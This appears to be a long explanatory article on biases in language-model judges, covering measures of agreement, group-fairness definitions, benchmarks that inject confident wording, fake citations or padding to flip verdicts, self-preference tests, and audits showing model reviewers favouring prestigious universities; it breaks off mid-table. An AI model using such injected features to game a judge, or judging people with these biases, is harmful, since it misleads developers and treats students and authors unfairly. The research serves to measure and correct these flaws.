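# Debiasing evaluations made by language models: reference benchmarks, rater representativeness and fairness constraints

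## What a model-made evaluation is and what it means for one to be biased

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. People first used these models to write, but since about 2023 they have also used them to evaluate, for example by marking an essay or picking the better of two answers to a question. A model in this role is called a judge, whether it evaluates a chatbot's answer, a student's essay or a job application. Judges are popular because human experts are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures mostly count the words a text shares with a reference answer, which is little use when many different answers would be acceptable. But judges make errors, and many of these errors go in the same direction every time the judge runs, so they do not average out over a large batch of texts.

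### How a judge works

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and described three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge gets a question with two answers and either picks one or declares a tie. In single answer grading, it gets one answer and returns a score. Reference-guided grading adds a correct solution to the input, which helps with mathematics, where a wrong answer in the input could mislead GPT-4 even on problems it could solve.

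A more general description comes from Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, who write a judge as a function. In words:

(result, explanation, feedback) = J(type, criteria, item, references)

The type is whether the model judges one item alone, compares two side by side, or ranks a whole list. The criteria are the instructions and the rubric, and the optional references are examples of correct work. The result is the only essential output, and it can be a number, a ranking, a label such as pass or fail, or a verbal assessment. Results from one type of evaluation cannot always be converted into results from another. An answer that scores 5 alone can lose a direct comparison with an answer that scores 4, and a judge that ranks A above B and B above C may rank C above A.

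Real set-ups are usually simple. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download, score 1,000 American school essays. Each model received a role ("expert essay rater"), the official rubric and the essay, and had to return a whole number from 1 to 6 with a rationale. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, asked for more detailed output. Their three models marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. For each one, they returned a percentage mark, a confidence score and a probability for every mark the university permits. The team dropped the confidence scores because they carried no information.

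A judge consists of both a model and its prompt. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts on each model. For Gemini 3 Flash, the typical error (root mean squared error) ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks out of 100 depending only on the prompt, and the university's full rubric made its marks worse. A claim that a model is or isn't biased therefore applies only to that model with the prompt and kind of text tested.

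In this basic form, a judge can use only its input and what it learned in training. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind that can run code, open a file or look up a claim before it returns a verdict.

AI developers use judges to compare models, to filter machine-written training data and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. In reinforcement learning, the scorer is often a reward model, which developers train on human preferences to give each output a numerical score. The literature review in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that reward models have the same weaknesses as other judges, including a tendency to score long answers higher. Bias does more damage in training than in a ranking of models, because the model being trained learns to produce whatever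 the scorer wrongly rewards.

Judges also score people. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) reviewed the evidence in *The black box of AI assessment* after their organisation, No More Marking, had used AI judges of pupils' writing for a year. Several bodies that run standardised language tests already use automated assessment (University of Gothenburg, *Is the use of AI for Language Assessments Reliable Enough?*), and such a test can decide whether someone may study, work or live in a country. Model-assisted peer review can favour elite institutions and prominent or senior authors, according to the research survey in *Need or Reputation?* (2026). *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) already listed hiring among the decisions that machine learning automates.

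### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, a judge is biased if its marks are higher or lower than the correct marks on average over all the texts. The models in the British study marked between 0.8 and 4.2 points below the human markers, depending on the model and the university. AI does not always mark lower than humans, however. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reported a study with the opposite result, and 12 of the 18 models marked the American essays lower than the human raters did, while the other six did not. Two versions of the same model, DeepSeek-V4, differed by 0.32 points on the six-point scale.

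An average error close to zero is weak evidence that a model is unbiased, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Kimi-K2.6 was off by only 0.01 points on average, but like every other model in the test, it scored strong essays lower and weak essays higher than human raters did. Essays that humans scored 6 got 4.00 on average from the models, and essays that humans scored 1 got 2.15. Some of this would happen with any judge, because an extreme human mark is partly due to chance variation in marking. The narrow spread of the models' marks is firmer evidence that they compress the scale. In the British study, the standard deviation of the machine marks was between 0.46 and 0.83 times that of the human marks.

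A second meaning of bias is dependence on features that should not matter. Four of them come up constantly:

- Position bias is favouring an answer because of the place in which it appears, for instance first of two.
- Length bias is favouring an answer because it is longer, or shorter, whatever its quality.
- Style bias is favouring an answer for its presentation, such as headings and bullet points, when a plain version has the same content.
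- Family bias is favouring text that the judge itself or a related model wrote.

Researchers also call length bias "verbosity bias", and they call a judge's preference for its own text "self-preference" or "self-enhancement bias". *BiasScope* (2026) has a longer list of biases, including authority bias, where a phrase like "studies show" raises the score, and sentiment bias, where the emotional tone raises it.

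The signed score in *Judging the Judges* (2026) is a simple way to measure any of these biases. The experimenter prepares pairs in which neither text is better and computes b = P(judge picks the target) − P(judge picks the other), where the target is the first text, the longer one, the formatted one or the one from the judge's own family. Suppose a judge compares two copies of the same text 100 times. A fair judge would call a tie every time. If the judge instead picks the first copy 60 times, picks the second 25 times and calls 15 ties, b is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35.

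The third meaning is unequal treatment of groups, in which the judge's errors differ from one group of people to another. A judge that gives native speakers of English four marks more than they deserve and second-language writers four marks fewer is biased in this sense, whatever feature of the text produced the difference.

A judge can be biased in one of these senses without being biased in the others. A judge that takes three marks off every essay has a wrong average, but it reacts to no irrelevant feature and treats no group worse than another. A judge that favours the first of two answers will still produce correct win rates over many comparisons if the experimenter shuffles the order, though each single verdict remains suspect. The judge with the four-mark errors has a correct average if the two groups are equally large. It may also pass a test with matched pairs (two inputs that differ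 only in one feature that should not matter, here the writer's name), because it reacts to the prose. Corsi and colleagues cite evidence that models can infer gender, race and first language from the text of an essay, and that the bias is most pronounced when the inference is correct.

Which features "should not matter" depends on the evaluation's purpose. Spelling matters in a spelling test but perhaps not in a history essay. The research survey in *Need or Reputation?* makes the general point that bias is a normative concept, and that somebody has to decide what the evaluation is for before anyone can measure a departure from it.

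### Measuring agreement

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the two basic quantities are sensitivity, the share of truly good items that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of truly bad items that it fails. Youden's J is their sum minus one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that performs at chance.

Most people report a simpler measure, percentage agreement, which is the share of items on which the judge and a human give the same verdict. It can be badly misleading when one verdict is rare. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check machine-written feedback on 366 faulty school programs. Human experts had found about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. The judges' sensitivity was mostly above 96%, but their specificity was typically below 25%, so they accepted most of the invalid feedback. Their percentage agreement still looks good because so little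 of the feedback was invalid. The table below gives percentage agreement for three judges on that mix of items. The first accepts everything, the second has rates at the edge of the typical range, and the third has the rates measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 14 at catching invalid feedback.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
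| Passes everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Edge of the typical range | 96% | 25% | 90.7% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The judge that does no evaluating has the highest percentage agreement, and the one that catches more than half of the bad items has the lowest.

Cohen's kappa is the usual repair. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck, given how often each of them uses each label:

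κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa exposes the judge that passes everything but hardly separates the other two. J does separate them, so it is useful to report sensitivity and specificity themselves. Kappa also depends on the mix of labels and on which items are included. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report a kappa of only about 0.48 for 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with expert preferences. Chance alone can hardly explain a drop that large. Their percentage leaves out the items on which the human declared a tie, and their kappa probably includes them.

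For marks on a scale, researchers use quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a near miss as less serious than a wild one:

κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

K is the number of possible scores on the scale, Oᵢⱼ is the number of items that got i from the human and j from the judge, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. A difference of two points counts four times as much as a difference of one. Rangel and Davalos observe that a judge that adds a point to every essay's score and a judge that pulls every score towards the middle can get a similar weighted kappa, but subtracting a constant corrects only the first.

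A judge can be consistent and still biased. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues found two judges in commercial use that had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but also marked position bias.

### Four definitions of fairness between groups

Suppose groups A and B each hand in 100 essays, and we know which ones are good. Group A has 70 good essays and group B has 40. A judge passes or fails the essays as follows.

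| | Good, passed | Good, failed | Bad, passed | Bad, failed | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 63 | 7 | 6 | 24 | 69 |
| Group B | 36 | 4 | 12 | 48 | 48 |

Demographic parity requires the same pass rate in both groups. This judge passes 69% of group A and 48% of group B, so it fails the criterion. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that demographic parity allows a judge to pass the good essays of one group and random essays of the other, so long as the percentages match. They also object that it rules out a perfect judge whenever the groups differ in their share of good essays. In this example, a perfect judge would pass 70% of group A and 40% of group B. To reach parity by passing 21 more essays from group B, this judge would have to pass at least 17 bad ones, because only four of the group B essays it failed are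 good. However, the count of "good" essays may itself be unfair to group B, in which case the case for parity is much stronger.

Hardt and colleagues instead proposed equalised odds, which requires the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups. The judge meets this criterion because it passes 90% of the good essays in each group (63 of 70 and 36 of 40) and fails 80% of the bad ones (24 of 30 and 48 of 60). A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal sensitivity.

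Calibration within groups requires that a verdict mean the same thing whoever receives it. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) defines it formally for numerical scores. Of the people in any one group who get a score of 0.8, for example, 80% should turn out to be positive cases. For a pass-or-fail judge, a pass should imply the same chance of a good essay in each group. Here, 63 of the 69 passed essays in group A are good (91%), compared with 36 of 48 in group B (75%). Someone who knew these figures would have reason to trust a pass from group B less, which would be unfair to the 36 students there who earned theirs. This judge satisfies equalised odds but fails calibration, and in general a score cannot have both properties when the groups differ in their share of good work.

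When a judge reports its confidence, its average error over a whole group can hide bias. The judge may score group B too high when its confidence is high and too low when its confidence is low, so that the errors cancel out. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) therefore defines a judge's bias towards a group as its largest average error on that group in any confidence band.

Kusner and colleagues define a decision as counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been just as likely had that person belonged to another group. Testing this takes more than swapping the name on an essay. If group membership affected which school the student went to, and the school affected the student's prose, then the prose has to change along with the name. A table of counts can't settle whether a decision meets this criterion, because working out what would change takes a causal model, which consists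 of equations describing what depends on what and the background factors about the person that stay fixed.

Their example is an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Drivers of a certain race also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so an insurer that looks at colour and ignores race will overcharge them. Deleting the protected attribute from the input can therefore create unfairness, and the same could happen with a judge that scores anonymous essays. The criterion's weakness is that somebody has to assume a causal model. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that the answer depends on which imagined worlds one chooses to compare with the real one. Researchers also dispute whether the criterion is new. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022)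 drew the reply *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

### The standard of comparison

Nearly every measure so far needs a correct mark or a true label. The essays in the table came with one, but for real essays it is usually the opinion of a human rater, and human raters disagree. Corsi and colleagues cite an older study of psychology marking in Britain in which the correlation between first and second markers ran from 0.47 to 0.93, depending on the course unit. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement on who did better and by how much, and 0 is none.) When a judge departs from a single human mark, either the judge or the human rater may be wrong.

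Using more raters would fix human errors that were only noise, but not errors that consistently favor certain essays. The human scores for the American essays may contain errors of this second kind. Their rank correlation with essay length was 0.73, compared with 0.42 for the typical model's scores. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of the essays half a point higher than the humans did and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower, which looks like a bias against long essays. But the human raters may have given too much credit for length, and the models may have been more accurate. Or school pupils who write more may tend to argue better, in which case the humans were right to score longer essays higher. Rangel and Davalos found that a formula using only word count, fitted to 100 human-scored essays, agreed with the human raters better (a weighted kappa of 0.688) than any of the 18 models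 did (0.604 at best). Fitting the average of the three best models to the same kind of sample only raised its agreement to 0.621. Either explanation could account for these results, and the scores alone are not enough to decide between them.

A judge's agreement with human raters can be meaningless. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the case of raters who have no real opinion on a question and produce one because the form requires it. Matching those answers teaches a judge nothing useful. Records of outcomes can also be biased. Kusner and colleagues give the example of arrests as a measure of crime: more police make more arrests, so the label is skewed before any model uses it. A record of whom a company hired in the past could have the same defect. Statistics alone cannot resolve these problems, because Hardt and colleagues proved that no test using only the verdict,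 the label and the group can distinguish certain situations that have different causes and that people might judge differently.

The best way around these problems is to build items whose correct evaluation follows from their construction. If two answers are identical, for example, any preference between them is an error, and no human needs to judge which is better. This works for position bias but less well for family bias. Zheng and colleagues suspected family bias in 2023 but could not establish it, because they saw no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

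## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

To test whether a judge favours confident language, a tester can take a question with a known answer and make the wrong answer sound more confident. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. The judge first compares two plain answers, one for each number. If it correctly picks 0.9, the tester changes the wrong answer to "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9" and asks again. The answer is still wrong, so if the judge now picks it, the confident wording probably made the difference.

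The same item can test for other biases without changing the correct verdict. The tester can pad the wrong answer with a phrase about a "detailed examination of the decimal values", put it under a bold heading, or add a citation to a nonexistent reference book.

If the judge gets the plain version wrong, the item doesn't count. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made a mistake in arithmetic, and Zhou's team keeps such mistakes apart from bias. Their score is a flip rate:

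flip rate = (items right before the change and wrong after it) / (items right before the change)

If a judge gets 80 of 100 plain items right, then gets 20 of those 80 wrong after the change, its flip rate is 25%.

### Swapping the order

The simplest change is to reverse the order of the two answers without editing them. This gives two measures. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders. Accuracy is the share of verdicts in which the better answer wins. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent but wrong whenever the shorter answer is better.

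Accuracy can also mislead when a judge sees each pair of answers in only one order. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, the better answer came first in all 500 pairs. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, picked it 86.4% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 79.6%, so Qwen looked like the better judge. When the better answer was moved to second place, Qwen reversed 45.8% of its correct verdicts and Claude reversed 9.6%. Qwen was therefore right in both orders on about 47% of the pairs, and Claude on about 72%.

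Some reversals are due to chance, since a judge's verdict on a close pair can vary from one run to the next. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, worked out how many reversals chance can explain. Suppose a judge picks answer A with probability p, wherever A appears. The two verdicts then name different winners with probability

R = 2p(1 − p)

This rate is at most 0.5, which it reaches when p is 0.5. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q has a reversal rate of q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 0.5 and reaches 1 when the judge always picks the first answer. A reversal rate above 0.5 is therefore evidence of position bias.

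Judges from four open-weight model families compared answers to 194 prompts, seeing every pair in both orders, and gave 9,312 verdicts. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of the pairs. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma 2, the same as for a judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time. It was 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5.

A judge can be biased towards a position even if it reverses fewer than half of its verdicts when the answers are swapped. For example, a judge that recognises the better answer in 60% of pairs and picks the first answer in the rest reverses only 40% of its verdicts. The direction of the reversals can help reveal the bias. If they are due to chance, the judge should pick the first answer in both orders about as often as it picks the second in both orders. The judge in this example would pick the first answer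 in both orders for every reversed pair.

### Twelve injected biases

JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built, applies this approach to 12 biases in four groups.

| Group | Biases | What the testers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length, authority, beauty (formatting), assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment, concreteness | Rewrote both answers so that the worse one has the feature and the better one lacks it |
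| Context | Bandwagon, superficial reflection | Added a claim that most people prefer the worse answer, or put "wait, wait, wait" before it |
| Presentation | Position | Moved the worse answer to first place |
| Diversity | Gender, race | Put a statement of identity in front of the better answer |

The team built the benchmark from a public collection of answer pairs in which human raters had already marked the better answer, so it relies on existing human judgments and needs no new ones. The team drew 500 pairs for each bias and used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the rewriting. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the answers in each pair that had been rewritten or given an added identity statement. The team kept a pair only if this model still preferred the answer that the humans had preferred. That left 4,504 items, with between 291 and 500 for each bias.

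Two doctoral students checked 100 of the rewritten items. They found that the rewriting had added the intended feature in 95 of them and that the better answer was still better in 97.

The team tested 11 generative judges, which write out a verdict, and 7 reward models. The tests of position and context did not apply to the reward models because they score one answer at a time. The table shows 8 of the 18 judges, and its last two columns count the verdicts that changed after the injection.

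| Judge | Accuracy before | Flip rate, all biases | Flip rate, length | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 384 | 291 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 22.5% | 444 | 222 |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 30.5% | 476 | 273 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 41.2% | 766 | 303 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 66.0% | 1,087 | 118 |
| Prometheus 7B v2 | 66.1% | 42.4% | 51.2% | 1,251 | 352 |
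| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | 83.0% | 11.4% | 15.5% | 288 | 243 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM | 83.1% | 23.3% | 38.2% | 588 | 161 |

The last two rows are reward models with almost the same accuracy, but one has twice the flip rate of the other, so accuracy on ordinary items is a poor guide to bias. Prometheus was trained specifically as a judge, yet it had the highest flip rate of all 18. Susceptibility also depends on the kind of bias. For example, o4-mini's flip rate was 30.5% for length but 5.6% for false authority. All 18 judges are from an earlier generation than the leading models of late 2026.

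The flip rate makes the strongest judges look more biased than they are, because it counts changes in only one direction. After the injection, 384 of Claude's verdicts went from right to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to right. The net loss was only 93 correct verdicts out of 4,504, or about two percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a net loss of 969, or more than 21 points. For the Skywork model, the counts in the two directions (288 and 243) were close enough that chance could explain the difference. Many of the changes in strong judges may be ordinary instability on close pairs. Reports of a flip rate should therefore include the changes in the other direction.

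### Biases nobody has listed

A benchmark with 12 biases can find only those 12. *BiasScope* automates the search for others. It uses two models, the judge under test and a larger "teacher" model, and starts from a list of seven known biases. Each round has five steps:

1. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in each pair so that it shows a bias from the list.
2. The judge compares the answers and explains its verdict.
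3. Where the verdict is wrong, the judge has to explain its reasoning further, which tends to bring out more of what misled it.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names the tendencies behind them and merges any that look alike.
5. The teacher adds each new tendency to the wrong answers in a second data set, JudgeBench, and the tendency joins the list if the judge's error rate goes up.

JudgeBench has 620 pairs of answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. One answer in each pair is objectively correct, so scoring a model's choice between them does not depend on anyone's preferences.

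The search ran for up to four rounds on seven small open-weight judges and found between 14 biases (for Qwen3-8B) and 48 (for Qwen2.5-1.5B). These included "novelty bias", a preference for new or unusual information, and "exact match bias", a preference for answers that repeat the source's wording. Adding such biases raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

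The count of biases is less reliable than the error rates. A candidate joins the list after any increase in errors, however small. "Moral licensing" was added for Qwen3-8B because the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three items. The error rate on the unchanged data varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from one round to the next. The same list has both "educational value bias" and "educational bias", and both "explanation bias" and "elaboration bias", so the merging step evidently missed some duplicates. It also includes "accuracy bias", although a judge is supposed to prefer accurate answers. Another run produced "factual error bias", which is the kind of plain mistake that Zhou and colleagues exclude.

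Many of the new biases may also be forms of length bias. With a Llama judge on a different data set, the rewriting raised the error rate from 24.9% to 46.4% and the average length of the worse answer from 183 to 241 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. Shortening the answers removed most of the increase, but it also removed some of the injected content, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of content. The researchers nevertheless conclude from the remaining three-point increase that length is not the main cause.

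The search finds weaknesses that carry over to larger models. The researchers used ten biases found in the smallest judge to make 6,200 new versions of the JudgeBench items. They kept the versions that fooled another model, Qwen3-32B, with the answers in both orders. After human checks, 1,178 items remained, which they named JudgeBench-Pro. GPT-4o's error rate was 36.7% on the original items and 74.7% on the new ones. The error rate of the best of the five judges tested, Doubao-Seed-1.6, rose from 11.9% to 20.4%. Because the researchers chose the items to mislead judges, these rates are useful for comparing judges but do not estimate how often a judge goes wrong in ordinary use.

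*Auditing the Judge*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, takes a different view of what should count as a bias. Its method, HUB-J, starts with cases in which a judge and human raters preferred different answers, and looks for features that explain the disagreement. It then turns to cases in which they agreed, changes the input in a controlled way, and measures how far the judge's decision shifts. (The method also corrects the verdicts, which is a matter for a later section.)

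By this standard, a judge's preference for long answers is a bias only if the human raters do not share it. This should prevent findings such as "accuracy bias", since people want accuracy too. But the method also reproduces the raters' errors. If raters give too much credit for length, as those of the American school essays may have done, the method would classify a judge's better verdicts as biased. JudgeBench avoids this problem, but only for questions with an objectively correct answer.

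### Measuring family bias

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and its answer is better than a rival's on 70 of them. If the model then judges the pairs and picks its own answer 70 times, it may be a perfect judge, but the signed score from the previous section would still be 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, which looks like a strong bias. To measure family bias, a tester has to hold answer quality fixed.

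Awuni and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed the judge. Each of their four model families supplied both judges and answers, but no judge was given text it had written. Every comparison split one point between two answers, with half a point each if the verdict reversed when their order was swapped.

The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.620 points on average and the other families' answers 0.460, a gap of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497 and the others 0.501, almost no gap. Yet both judges favored their own family by the same amount. In each case, the other three judges gave lower scores, 0.544 for Qwen answers and 0.421 for Yi answers, so the Qwen and Yi judges each added 0.076 points to their own family's score. The Yi judge's bias didn't show up as a gap because Yi's answers were the weakest of the four families, while Qwen's were the strongest.

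The corrected figure was positive for all four families, from 0.034 for Llama to 0.084 for Gemma, and averaged 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points. In the top ten of AlpacaEval, a public ranking of chatbots, neighbours are typically about one point apart. The two measures are not the same, but a bias of this size could plausibly change the order of close competitors.

To test whether judges are better at seeing the merits of text from their own family, the researchers had people label 400 of the pairs without knowing which models had written them. Accounting for these labels did not shrink the effect. However, the labels were noisy, as the two annotators whose work the researchers kept agreed on only 266 pairs.

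Familiarity is a more promising explanation. A language model assigns a probability to every token of a text, and text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable per token to that judge as other text. Adding this predictability to the statistical model cut the family effect by 61%. This does not establish that familiarity causes the effect, because something else could both make the text more predictable and lead the judge to rate it as better.

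Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, studied the narrower question of whether judges favour their own text, and held quality fixed in another way. They had 20 models answer 100 questions. Two outside models, from OpenAI and Google, scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both suggested cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar, and their answers averaged 9.25 and 9.375.

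Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, in both orders. The measure of bias is

β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is the share of pairs in which the model picked its own answer both times. The baseline ρ₀ comes from pairs written by two other models. It is the share in which the judge picked one answer, designated in advance, both times.

Some models favoured their own answers, and others favoured those of other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, so β was +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in only 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, so β was −0.229. Seven of the 20 models often failed to recognise the better answer even when the quality gap was large, so their β values mean little. Among the other 13, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured other models' answers by more than 0.08, and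 three were close to neutral. Ability did not predict neutrality, as LongCat favoured its own answers despite being the best of the 20 at recognising clearly better ones.

Subtracting the baseline corrects for verdicts that depend on order, but it doesn't remove general preferences for a style or a length, as the researchers say it does. Their formula counts every pair of answers from two other models twice, once with each answer as the designated one. Whenever the judge is consistent, exactly one of the two counts is a success, so the baseline is half of the judge's consistency rate, whatever style or length it prefers. A model that prefers long answers and also writes them will therefore still appear to favour itself.

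The study relies on two other models to judge which answers are equally good, and their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66. When human experts grouped answers by quality, their groupings agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs in a deliberately difficult sample. The study also doesn't separate a model's preference for its own text from a preference for text from related models, which Awuni's design measures.

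Judges that read images as well as text can also show family bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested such judges and found that every one favoured its own output to some degree. In nine of the 12 pairings between different models based on Qwen, the judge favoured the related model's output. Yang's team found several judges that tended to disfavour their own output, so the size and even the direction of self-preference may depend on the models, the task and the measure. Testing the particular judge is safer than assuming that it favours its own output.

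### Where constructed tests go wrong

These tests rely on the change not affecting the quality of the answer, but sometimes it does. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a user wrote "I want to argue with you", and the better answer offered a civil debate and asked for a topic. The rewrite was supposed to give the worse answer nicer formatting, but it produced a well-organised guide to arguing that was more useful than the originally better answer. A judge that picked the guide would have been right, and the team discarded the item.

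*BiasScope* has the same problem on a small scale. By another model's count, 6.6% of the supposedly wrong answers matched the correct one before rewriting, and 8.5% did afterwards. The statements of identity in JudgeBiasBench are a harder case, because a judge could mark down an answer that opens with "I am black" before comparing two decimals simply because the remark is irrelevant, so audits that vary a person's identity need a better control.

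Filtering out bad items introduces its own error. JudgeBiasBench keeps a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still prefers the better answer. This removes pairs in which the rewriting changed the quality, but also pairs in which the bias led Gemini to choose the worse answer. The filter removed 209 of the 500 length items, and nobody knows how many were removed for each reason. A judge that shares Gemini's weaknesses will therefore score better on this benchmark than it should. Having people check both the discarded and the retained items would correct this.

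In the seven superficial-quality tests, the worse answer always has the suspect feature. A judge that marked down every long or confident answer would get a perfect score, although it would be just as biased as one that marked such answers up. A fairer design would put the feature on the better answer in half of the items. The imbalance matters most when developers train a judge on such data, because the judge could learn to penalise the feature.

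Injected flaws can also be unlike natural ones. Real answers seldom cite a book called *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*, and few judges will see "wait, wait, wait" between two essays. In ordinary text, length, formatting and confidence occur together and often accompany real quality. A high flip rate shows that a feature can change a verdict, but a university can't use that rate alone to work out how many of last year's marks were wrong because of the feature. That number also depends on how often the feature appears and how close the competing answers are.

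Publication weakens these tests over time. JudgeBiasBench and JudgeBench-Pro both start from public data, and a model that was trained on the items may give the right verdict from memory, passing the test while still biased. The order swap is the least exposed to this problem because a tester can apply it to private texts that no model has seen. The other changes also work on new texts, but someone has to check again that the better answer is still better after each edit.

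## Audits of models that score people and their work

A judge should give a research paper the same score whoever wrote it. In a matched-pair audit, an auditor tests this by submitting the same paper twice, changing only the author's name or university, and comparing the scores. These changes leave the paper's content the same, so the auditor avoids the accidental improvements that spoiled some of the rewritten answers in JudgeBiasBench.

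The method comes from studies of human employers, in which researchers answer job advertisements with invented CVs. They can't send an employer the same CV under several names without revealing the experiment, so they need many CVs, which also differ in quality. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, point out that a model with no memory between sessions can score the same text any number of times, which removes this problem.

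### The estimate and its standard error

For each text i, let dᵢ be its score under one identity minus its score under the other. With n texts,

effect = d̄ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. An interval of two standard errors on either side of d̄ will contain the true effect in about 95% of audits.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of essays an audit needs. Suppose essay scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks, and the two scores of the same essay have a correlation of 0.95. Then s, the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores, is 10 × √(2 × 0.05), or about 3.2 marks, and 100 essays give a standard error of 0.32. If the auditor instead compared 100 essays by one group with 100 different essays by another, the standard error would be 1.4. Reducing it to 0.32 would take 2,000 essays from each group.

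Running the judge repeatedly on one essay gives a more precise score for that essay. But if the judge scores 10 essays 50 times each, the sample size for any claim about essays in general is still 10. Likewise, an audit that compares one man's name with one woman's may pick up something peculiar to those two names, so auditors use several names for each group.

### Reviewers that see the author's name

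In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them and rejected the rest. Each prompt contained the full paper and one invented author, and the model had to rate the paper from 1 to 10. The author had a male or a female name and came from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities. Each group of universities therefore had 16 author profiles, which gave 16 × 16 = 256 comparisons between the groups for each paper.

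Most comparisons were ties, but in the rest, all nine models more often favoured the highly ranked universities. The gap was widest for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. On accepted papers, it gave the higher rating to the highly ranked university in 25.2% of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 7.4%. The models also favoured authors with 100 publications at top venues over authors with none, and senior researchers over undergraduates. Gender had no consistent effect.

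Some of these differences would change a decision. QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, would have accepted 21.4% of the rejected papers if they came from a highly ranked university and 17.5% if they came from a lower-ranked one. It would have rejected 3.2% of the accepted papers if they came from a highly ranked university and 7.9% if they came from a lower-ranked one. Some reviews mentioned the affiliation openly. One listed the University of Lagos as a concern because it might lack resources, and another read, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

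The bias looks far larger in the probabilities behind the ratings. A model assigns a probability to each possible rating and then, in this experiment, states the most likely one. The researchers also computed the expected rating, the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. The table gives results for accepted papers. Each cell in the middle columns shows the percentages of comparisons won by the highly ranked university, won by the lower-ranked one, and tied. The last column is calculated from these figures, excluding ties.

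| Judge | Stated rating | Expected rating | Highly ranked share of untied comparisons (stated, expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
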